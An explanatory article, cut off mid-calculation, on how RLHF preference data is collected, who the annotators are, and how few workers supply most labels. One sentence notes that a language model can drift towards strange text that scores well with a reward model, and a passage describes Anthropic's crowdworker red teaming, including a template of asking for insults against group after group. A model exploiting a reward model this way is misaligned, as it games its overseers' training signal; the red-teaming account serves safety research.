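# Who supplies the human preferences used to train AI

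## How human choices train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people are likely to prefer. The model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This training alone does not make the model useful, because it may ignore an instruction, invent facts, or produce text that reads like a web page when the user wanted an answer. In RLHF, people then compare the model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. These people are called annotators, and they include contractors, online pieceworkers and volunteers.

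In work published in 2017, researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They then applied it to summaries of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the full range of requests people were making to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Annotators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. About 40 contractors supplied the training judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure had fitted the model to the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers instructing them, not to human values in general.

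Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From a click to a changed model

Ouyang and colleagues wrote the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" to resemble their users' requests. Suppose the model generates two responses to it, A with five concrete steps and B with five encouraging generalities. An annotator reads both and clicks on A. The developer now has one preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and a record of which one the annotator chose.

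The record of a choice doesn't include the reason for it, and the chosen response isn't necessarily good. As Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work. Anthropic, like others, then reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The annotator is also usually not the person who wanted the answer. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, and the annotators had to infer from the text alone what each customer had meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the annotators' interpretation could differ from what the customer intended.

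To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team showed annotators between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent evidence, since one person made them all at one moment about one prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the model learning from them overfitted after a single pass, picking up the quirks of the examples at the expense of the general pattern. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together fixed this. The advertised number of comparisons in a preference dataset can therefore be many times the number of occasions on which someone sat down and judged.

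The comparisons go to a reward model. This is a second language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that connects two scores to a choice. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A will win 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of example answers their annotators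 had written.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until it gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The further a choice is from the model's prediction, the larger the adjustment. If the model gave A a 73% probability and the annotator clicked on A, the adjustment widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given B. If the annotator clicked on B, the adjustment pushes the scores the other way with a strength of 0.73. A mistaken click therefore has more effect on an easy comparison than on a close one. When A's score is three higher than B's, a mistaken click on B pushes the scores about twenty times as hard as a correct click on A, though many correct clicks will eventually outweigh it.

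The InstructGPT reward model predicted human choices only roughly. In a test that divided the annotators into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. Some of that error is unavoidable because the annotators agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, and a model that gives each response a single score can't match all of them when they disagree.

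The language model itself does not change until this stage. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No annotator reads the prompts or the responses. InstructGPT was trained this way on 31,000 prompts, none of which had human labels. This is how a fairly small number of human choices shapes a model's behaviour on requests that no annotator ever saw.

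The objective is to maximise the predicted reward while staying close to the starting model. For each response, the training procedure takes the score and subtracts a penalty, which is a coefficient, beta, times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the updated model assigns to the response divided by the probability that the starting model assigned to it. A larger beta keeps the updated model closer to the starting model. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what annotators compared, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards strange text that scores well but that no person would choose.

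A low beta turns a moderate majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour in the model, even though real training runs stop short of the objective's exact optimum. As an illustration, let the starting model in the example be equally likely to write A and B, with A one point ahead. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/beta). With beta at 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1, so the model writes A in 73% of the cases where it writes either, which matches the predicted share of annotators' choices. With beta at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so users would almost never see B, although more than a quarter of the annotators' choices would have gone to it.

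Developers have to collect comparisons repeatedly. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one, because each model has its own typical phrasing and failures. Lambert reports that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages. Developers therefore need a large number of judgements in a short time at each stage.

### Four places to find annotators

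Developers have met that demand from four sources. An open marketplace is a website where any registered worker can take posted tasks, usually for a piece rate. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was the best-known example. A research panel, such as Prolific, offers tasks to registered participants, whom the buyer can filter by stated traits like age, country or first language. A managed vendor recruits, trains and supervises annotators for the developer. The fourth source is volunteers and users, who give judgements while using a product, generally without pay. Projects often combine these sources. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and Scale AI, a managed vendor, and admitted to the main team only people who did well on a screening test.

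Large developers now usually buy preference data from vendors. Lambert, describing the experience of buying such data rather than surveying contracts, puts a small order at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and the data should be visibly improving the model by the later weeks. Annotators who can judge mathematics or code have to be booked weeks ahead. Lambert compares how vendors schedule workers to how laboratories schedule jobs on their computing clusters, which suggests that buyers have little room to pause and reconsider who is doing the judging.

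Collecting preferences from users costs much less than paying people to provide them. ChatGPT has at times shown people two responses side by side and asked which they prefer. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, does the same with models from competing companies and lets visitors declare a tie. Many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a rating of one response instead of a comparison. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and log the one the user picks. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on these signals or only uses them to compare models. The kinds of people in each of these pools also differ a good deal.

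Much of the older research on crowdworkers (annotators recruited online for small tasks) took place on MTurk, which began as an internal Amazon system. According to IEEE Spectrum, an Amazon manager had worked out how to distribute simple but hard-to-automate work to many people in parallel, and Jeff Bezos decided to sell the method as a service. Amazon opened it to the public in 2005. The name refers to an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, and Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Businesses and researchers posted small jobs such as transcribing a recording, labelling a picture or answering a survey, often for a few cents each, and paid only after accepting the work. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce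 it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this was never a recent count of active workers.

In 2018 Amazon tried to recast its Mechanical Turk marketplace as a source of training data for AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and announced the full closure in late August. It shut the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). That day it also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon products that customers had used to order labels and human reviews.

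Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk (MTurk). It also named no official replacement, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The work had been moving elsewhere for years. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies now recruiting people to train models. Krista Pawloski's essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, adds Outlier, Appen and Telus. Pawloski first worked on MTurk in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' group Turkopticon. Most of these successors are closer to managed vendors than to open marketplaces. They sell a selected workforce, often one with professional qualifications, whereas MTurk sold access to whoever was logged in.

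### What people still judge in late 2026

At the time of the closure, developers could get much of their training signal without asking a crowd to compare responses. Automatic checks are the cheapest substitute. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and mark the correct response as preferred. Programs can also check instructions that set a testable condition. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check whether the model complied.

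AI feedback replaces the annotator with a model. A developer gives the judging model a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and asks which response fits the principle better. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 called Constitutional AI. Toloka, a company that sells data work, describes the original procedure in *Claude models explained*. The model criticises and rewrites its own responses using the principles, then produces preference data for reinforcement learning. Human judgement remains part of the process, but much of it moves from the many annotators who each judge particular responses to the few people who write the principles.

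Experts can also write grading criteria for a model to apply. For each task, a specialist lists what a good answer must include or avoid, with marks for each point, and a model grades responses against the list. For a question about a medicine, a doctor might award marks for mentioning a dangerous interaction and deduct them for a wrong dose. Once written, the list can be used to grade any number of responses. Annotators need to know the subject to write such a list, whereas people without that knowledge can still choose which of two answers they prefer.

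None of these methods settles which answer to the question about regaining enthusiasm for a career is better. A program can count five ideas, and a grading list can reward concreteness, but developers still need to ask people whether a discouraged person would find A or B more helpful. The same is true of tone, tact and the right length. Lambert sees another large role for people in writing training prompts and supplying tasks at the edge of what models can do. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. It also describes the aim of the later stages of training as behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of values. Anthropic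 therefore uses both people's choices and written principles, but it gives no figure for either.

Other current documents are no more exact. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, chats on which users had left feedback, data from employees' use of internal models, and text generated by other models. Anthropic does not state who expressed the preferences or how many of them came from people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not use the word "preference". It lists sources including ChatGPT and Codex interactions from users who had not opted out, output from three earlier GPT models, and data created by vendors. OpenAI also worked with "experienced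 professionals" on data about real office work, but does not specify whether they wrote answers, grading criteria or comparisons.

Google is the most explicit of the three about using human preferences in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the materials for the later stages of training. Google (2026) repeated the phrase in its July summary for the EU but did not say how much data it used or describe the people who supplied it. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for its account of how it acquires data.

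Lambert judges that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent public collections are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia. EU rules have not yet supplied the missing information. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, examined 80 of the summaries the rules require and found vague and incomplete information. It could find no summary for another 46 models.

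## Who the workers, volunteers and users are

Most of what outsiders know about annotators comes from surveys of workers on the platforms where developers recruit. Researchers can't draw a random sample for these surveys because nobody outside a platform has a list of its workers. Pew Research Center explains that the best available method on MTurk was to post a paid task that asked workers about themselves. The results therefore cover only workers who were online, saw the task and thought it worth doing.

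### How large the workforce is

Writers on the labour behind AI cite estimates of 150 to 430 million workers from *Working Without Borders* by Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), a World Bank report on online gig work. These estimates cover all online gig workers, not just annotators. Online gig work includes any paid task that a person finds through an internet platform and delivers online, such as software development, logo design, bookkeeping, legal consulting and translation. Small tasks such as tagging images and answering surveys, often called microwork, are one of eight categories.

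To reach the lower figure, 154 million, Datta and colleagues identified 545 platforms and found the number of registered workers for about 60% of them. They predicted the numbers for the rest from web traffic. They divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which workers in their surveys had registered. The result leaves out China, according to the slides for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*. Many people who open an account never work. The researchers estimated the number of active workers at about 52 million, based on visits to the sites.

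The higher figure, 435 million, comes from extrapolating an online survey in 17 countries and includes people who do a few hours of such work a week. Only 132.5 million counted as "main" gig workers, and even they could include someone who spent 20 hours a week on gig work and earned just over a quarter of their income from it.

The World Bank's estimate that online gig workers make up 4.4% to 12.5% of the global labour force covers freelancing as well as microwork, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli noted in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023). *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024), which Casilli co-authored, applied the same percentages to microworkers alone.

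Estimates of how many people train large general-purpose models are far smaller and not much firmer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, puts the number at "likely tens of thousands" and adds that public data do not allow an exact count. Adding up the platforms' own membership figures would count many workers more than once, because workers often belong to several platforms. Miceli and colleagues found that 41% of the European microworkers they surveyed used more than one platform, and that this group used 3.4 on average.

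### Mechanical Turk from 2015 to 2017

The most thorough survey of any of these pools is *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, but the pool it describes no longer exists. They posted a questionnaire on MTurk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. Each copy went to one worker, who was paid five cents for about 30 seconds' work, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days.

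Three quarters of the workers surveyed lived in the United States, 16% in India, and less than 2% in any other single country. Women made up 51% of all the workers and 55% of the Americans, but men were the majority in most other countries. Sixty percent of the workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans. The American workers had a median household income of about $47,000, compared with $57,000 nationally.

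Because the same people could answer month after month, Difallah and colleagues could check how far these figures were distorted by self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to join a pool and take a task. Someone who answers in ten different months is more willing to take five-cent surveys than someone who answers once, and if the more willing workers share a trait, it will look more common in the pool than it is. Sex, income and household size had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, and age had only a small one. Indian workers, however, had 1.46 times the odds of taking part, and the researchers concluded that India's true share was nearer 10% to 14%. They could correct only for traits they had asked about, which did not include education or political views.

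They estimated the size of the pool with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose 1,000 workers answer in March and 1,000 in April, and 100 people are in both groups. If everyone is equally likely to answer, a tenth of the whole pool answered in March, so the pool holds about 10,000 people. The general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and m is the number of people in both. MTurk workers were far from equally likely to answer. The keen ones turned up in both groups, which made m too large and the estimate too small. With the spread of keenness Difallah and colleagues found, this formula would detect fewer than a quarter of the workers.

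Using a fuller model that allowed for the differences in keenness, they estimated that 78% of workers had never answered the survey. That put the pool at about 178,800 people over the 28 months, with some 2,450 available at any given moment. The total depends on how they assumed keenness was distributed, and another method gave a lower bound of about 98,000. Half of the workers left within 12 to 18 months, so a two-year-old profile of MTurk mostly described people who had since left.

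### Prolific and its filters

Prolific, a research panel, claims in *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* that it has more than 300,000 verified participants in over 38 countries, who together speak over 80 languages. It says they include specialists in law, healthcare, computer science and mathematics.

The make-up of Prolific's whole panel matters less than MTurk's did, because the buyer decides who sees a task. Prolific offers more than 300 filters and sells samples meant to be representative of the United States or the United Kingdom. A developer could recruit a cross-section of British adults for one project and only programmers for the next. An outsider would therefore need the buyer's settings as well as a profile of the panel to know who supplied a set of preferences.

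### Egypt, Europe and Latin America

Much of the survey work outside the United States comes from DiPLab, a research group that Casilli co-founded. It studied France in 2019 and Brazil in 2023 before turning to Egypt. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues posted a 133-question Arabic questionnaire as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. It took about half an hour, and 639 people completed it.

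Of the Egyptian workers, 76% were men and 74% were between 18 and 34. Most were single and lived in cities, especially Cairo and Alexandria. Of the 671 who answered the question about education, 496 had at least a bachelor's degree. Nearly half had another job, but only 81 of 666 worked in an occupation that employers usually regard as high-skilled. They spent an average of 12 hours a week on the platforms.

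These workers have closer ties to large technology companies than the names of the two platforms suggest. Most respondents had used UHRS, on which Microsoft pays people to judge the output of its AI and search products. Workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker. But respondents also tested apps, watched videos and clicked "like" on posts for money, so the survey describes a pool from which annotators come, and not everyone in it judges model responses. The survey misses people who do data work in a vendor's offices, and probably many who were unwilling to take a half-hour survey.

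In focus groups that Raymond and colleagues held in 2025, some workers believed that hiding a degree improved their chances of getting tasks. One asked whether to stop mentioning an engineering qualification. If such beliefs are common, profiles on these platforms will understate how educated the workers are, and buyers who filter by stated education will miss some of the people they want.

Egypt is not the only place where most of the workers are men. Raymond and colleagues compare their results with a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, based on a survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries. In developing countries, only one worker in five was a woman. The average age was 33, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree.

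The gender balance is more even in Europe. Miceli and colleagues gathered 577 questionnaires through online platforms in nine countries between March 2023 and April 2024. Women were 41% of respondents, and the median age was 27. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 37%, and another 27% had a master's or equivalent. About a third had a permanent salaried job. Nearly 15% were unemployed and looking for work, more than twice the rate in the euro area. 21% were born outside the country they lived in.

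Those averages mostly reflect southern Europe. Portugal supplied 33% of the respondents, Italy 20% and Spain 14%, although Germany, also in the survey, has about eight times Portugal's population. Miceli and colleagues link this to high unemployment in the three countries. They also held interviews and focus groups with employees of outsourcing firms, whom a questionnaire on open platforms would not reach.

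A larger European survey found similar patterns in education and migration. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team posted a short questionnaire as a microtask on several platforms and received more than 5,000 replies. Many respondents were highly educated people at some distance from the ordinary labour market, such as migrants and people caring for relatives.

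A much smaller study shows most clearly how the results depend on the way respondents are recruited. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 Latin American annotators between May and August 2025. Some were recruited through MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics, and others through WhatsApp and Signal groups, where annotators passed the questionnaire on to people they knew. Women made up 68.8% of the respondents, yet almost everyone recruited through MTurk and Qualtrics was a man. The sample is too small to establish the share of women in the region's workforce. Some respondents also probably skipped the question, because 68.8% matches 11 people out of 16 but no whole number out of 30. Mushro also has a tie to the industry through the annotation vendor Sapien AI. Even so, the difference between recruitment routes is a reason not to generalise from any one platform.

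Mushro adds that customers strongly prefer European Spanish to Latin American varieties. Paid work can therefore go mainly to people with the favoured accent or dialect, even when the pool contains many other speakers of the language.

### Americans who work for vendors

People who work for managed vendors may never appear on an open marketplace. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity reached some of these workers in the United States with a questionnaire. The two groups circulated it on social media and through workers' networks between April and July 2025, and 160 people replied.

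The respondents named 28 vendors as employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Of those who gave their gender, 52% were women, 39% men, 6% genderqueer or non-binary and 2% transgender. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80% were White, 10% Hispanic, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. About 45% had no other job.

About four in five respondents were employees, most of them part-time, and the rest were independent contractors. This arrangement is more conventional than MTurk's but not much more stable, since the median respondent had been with their current employer for a year. Thirty-four percent reported a disability. In interviews, workers said the job suits people who can't work outside the home because of their health or caring duties.

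TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* probably favoured people with complaints. The organisers said in the invitation that they wanted to support groups "working to build worker power". When the results were published in September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented them as proof that poor conditions are also widespread in American data work. Workers content with their jobs had less reason to respond and were less likely to be in the networks that shared the link. This matters more for the findings on pay and stress than for those on sex or race, but the latter also depend on who belongs to the networks. Respondents' job titles ranged from search quality rater to content writer, so here too only some of them compared model responses.

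### The professionals

As models improved, developers began to need people who could tell whether an answer in chemistry or law was right. Companies such as Mercor have built a business on recruiting them. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, has advertised for experts in biology, Malay and writing code in Spanish, as Rojas reported for AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*.

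The largest set of figures on this tier comes from Deel, a company that handles contracts and payroll for firms hiring across borders. In *Teaching AI to think*, an article for Deel, Cunningham (2026) counts more than 70,000 "AI trainers" at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. Of these, 58% worked in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines, 2.1% in Canada and 1.7% in Kenya. Deel sorts them into nine kinds: generalist, mathematician, biologist, physicist, chemist, doctor, psychologist, translator and software tester.

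Cunningham treats the 70,000 as the size of the profession, but Deel, a payroll company, has records only of the workers its clients hire. That may explain why its account of where labellers live differs so much from Casilli's. Casilli, drawing on interviews with workers in 30 countries, told AFP that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and that most live in low-wage countries. A worker in Cairo or Caracas whom a platform pays directly, at a few cents a task, would not appear in Deel's records. Deel's data describe the contracted and better-paid part of the workforce, although nearly a third of those workers earn only $15 to $20 an hour.

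The choice of subject also affects who does the judging. Women hold 55% of the psychologist roles in Deel's data but 26% of the mathematician roles. A developer that shifts its budget from everyday conversation to mathematics will therefore tend to get a higher share of male annotators.

Some of the professionals who train AI are at the start of their careers. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four freelance journalists, in Canada, India, Germany and the United States, who took AI training work. Two had looked for entry-level media jobs after university and found none. One became a data labelling analyst for Meta. The other, Khaleda Khan, went to xAI, where she worked on Grok's Hindi and Urdu and found more colleagues from the humanities than from technology. The journalist in India joined Invisible Technologies because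 freelance reporting did not cover her bills. The interviews show that a weak job market leads some qualified people to AI training, but four are too few to show how common this is.

### Volunteers and users

Unpaid contributors are not necessarily a more diverse group than paid ones. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, collected conversations and ratings from over 13,000 people and released them in 2023. Anyone could take part online. According to the project's paper, 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. These figures can only describe contributors who gave details about themselves, but the imbalance is greater than in any of the paid pools with comparable figures, most likely because the project appealed to people who already followed AI and open-source software.

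Visitors to Arena, the public site for comparing models, are harder to describe because they could vote without answering questions about themselves. In a 2024 paper, its creators said they expected users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

Much more is known about the users of ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and outside economists inferred users' sex from their first names. By mid-2025, 52% of the users whose names they could classify had typically feminine names, up from 37% at the start of 2024. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from adults. These figures cover all users, and the minority who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two responses may be a different mix.

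The table sets the pools beside ChatGPT's users and the American public. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Basis of the figures | Where they live | Women | Age | Education and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk workers, 2015–17 | 39,461 people who took a five-cent survey | 75% US, 16% India before correction | 51% | 60% born after 1980 | – |
| Prolific participants | Company's own claims | Over 38 countries | Depends on the buyer's filters | Depends on the buyer's filters | Includes subject specialists |
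| Egyptian platform workers, 2024 | 639 people who completed a survey task | Egypt | 24% | 74% aged 18–34 | Most have a degree; nearly half have another job |
| European platform workers, 2023–24 | 577 questionnaires | Nine countries, 33% in Portugal | 41% | Median 27 | 64% have a bachelor's or master's degree; 34% have a permanent job |
| US data workers, 2025 | 160 replies through social media and workers' networks | US | 52% | – | 55% have another job |
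| AI trainers on Deel, 2025 | Over 70,000 people hired by Deel's clients | 58% US | 26% of mathematicians, 55% of psychologists | – | Nine specialisms |
| OpenAssistant volunteers, 2023 | Contributors' descriptions of themselves | Worldwide | At most 11% | Median 26 | – |
| Arena voters, 2024 | Site records and the creators' expectations | Worldwide, mostly using English | – | – | Mainly hobbyists and researchers |
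| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Account data and first names | Worldwide | About 52% | Ages 18–25 sent 46% of adults' messages | – |
| US public of working age | Population statistics | US | About half | 40% born after 1980 | – |

Where researchers have measured age, annotators tend to be younger than the public, and this is the most consistent difference between the two. Whether it makes a pool unrepresentative depends on whom the annotators are supposed to represent. A group with a median age of 27 is much younger than the adult population of any European country, but it may be fairly close in age to the people who use ChatGPT most. The Egyptian workers and the OpenAssistant volunteers include too few women to match either population.

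## How few people supply most of the labels

Surveys of platforms and vendors describe everyone a developer might recruit, but for any particular model a developer works with a much smaller group, and a few members of that group may do most of the judging. The evidence comes from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between 2020 and 2022, when developers still described their annotators in some detail. Newer models replaced the ones in these papers long ago, so the figures may not match how developers collect preferences in 2026.

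### The teams behind early models

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts came before InstructGPT and used much the same method. The company recruited annotators through Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 13 were women. The nationality figures are consistent with 20 answers: nine Americans, six Filipinos and one person from each of five other countries.

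For InstructGPT, OpenAI again hired labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the team of about 40 labelers, and 19 replied. They published the results as percentages, which hides how few people each figure represents. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos (22%), four Bangladeshis (22%), three Americans (17%) and one person each (5%) from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a degree.

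The American share of respondents fell from 45% to 17% between two projects at the same company, even though the projects had two recruitment channels in common. Some of that drop could be chance, since so few people replied, but it is still a reason not to assume that one project's annotators resemble the next one's.

Later accounts have also misread the InstructGPT survey. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers disclose, states that 53% of the annotators were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. In the survey, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17% gave their nationality as American. OpenAI published no survey answers about where people lived. Ouyang and colleagues write that most of the team lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, but they give no percentages.

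The 53% is doubtful even as a measure of ethnicity. The published list of options has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian annotators probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest fit. Four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and one Indian would account for nine of the ten people who chose it.

Because OpenAI could not legally pick contractors by demographic traits, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. It considered their answers alongside tests of how often they agreed with its researchers. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with contractors doing the work full time. To save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so for most of the data nobody can tell whether a second contractor would have chosen differently.

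The customers who wrote most of the prompts were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the customer base towards OpenAI's own networks.

Google spread its judgements more widely for LaMDA, a dialogue model it described in 2022. A vendor supplied 116 American crowdworkers, who checked about 48,000 responses against a list of safety rules. Three people judged each response, and it passed a rule if at least two of them found no violation. Five people rated whether a response made sense. Google also tried to recruit a varied group for the safety checks. The group was 41% White, 27% Black and 15% Hispanic, with some people counted in more than one category.

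LaMDA's annotators gave yes, no or maybe answers about single responses rather than making preference comparisons. Google used their labels to filter and rank responses, not for RLHF. The project still shows that a large developer could pay for several opinions on each response and recruit a varied group of annotators. The people who held the test conversations were less varied. They included Google employees, 60% were men, and 91% had a degree.

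### A few workers and most of the data

These figures don't show how the team divided the work. Anthropic gave more detail about its first assistant models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), American workers on MTurk chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The workers had to hold "Master" status, which Amazon gave to people with strong records. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so the researchers checked quality by reading only the most prolific workers' conversations. They kept a selected group of those workers for the rest of the project.

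The same paper contains another 80% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic hired people through both MTurk and Upwork, and MTurk workers as a whole supplied about 80% of the datasets. That figure compares the two platforms and doesn't show how many people did the work.

Anthropic's first batch of data contained 86,000 comparisons. If 20 people made 80% of them, they averaged about 3,400 each. Workers also wrote the human side of every conversation, so a prolific worker's interests influenced both the prompts and the choices between answers.

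Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That wisdom depends on many independent judgements whose errors cancel out, and 20 people provide far fewer of these than the size of the dataset suggests. The researchers also discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times might have moved on to more esoteric conversations.

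Anthropic kept most of this work in the United States because it had tried MTurk workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower in spot checks. Bai and colleagues note that they did not study the difference systematically.

Labeling was at least as concentrated for OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report that 10 contractors from Upwork provided about 25% of the data and 46 from the vendor Surge AI provided about 75%. Five people provided around half of the data. These shares include both comparisons and demonstrations, in which a person used the browser to answer a question, and the paper does not report them separately.

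The time each task took may help explain why so few people did so much of the work. A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations add up to roughly 5,100 hours. If the top five did the same mix of tasks as everyone else, they averaged more than 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. Most people who sign up for freelance work will not spend that long on one project.

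Anthropic found a similar pattern among people it paid to attack its models, a practice called red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to make a model produce something harmful. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and Anthropic used many of these choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. This project shared data with Anthropic's assistant work, so the two examples are not fully independent.

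Some red-teamers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter each time. Someone working this way can add many conversations to a dataset but few ideas about what counts as harm.

### The effective number of annotators

A count of heads treats someone who made 3,000 choices the same as someone who made three. The effective number of annotators corrects for this. Write p₁ for the share of the work done by the first person, p₂ for the second person's share, and so on. The effective number is

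N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If ten people each do a tenth of the work, the squares of their shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one of the ten does 91% and the others do 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. Squaring makes large shares dominate the total, so a long list of occasional contributors barely changes the result. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

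For Anthropic's early data, suppose that 20 people shared 80% of the work equally, which is 4% each. Bai and colleagues give no total for the other workers, so suppose there were 200 of them and that each did 0.1%. The sum of squares is

20 × 0.04² + 200 × 0.001² = 0.0320 + 0.0002 = 0.0322

and 1 divided by 0.0322 is about 31. A pool of 220 people therefore amounts to about 31 equal contributors. The guess of 200 hardly matters. With only 20 other workers the answer would be 29, and with a million it would still be 31.

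For WebGPT, let the top five do 10% each and the other 51 share the remaining half equally, at about 0.98% each:

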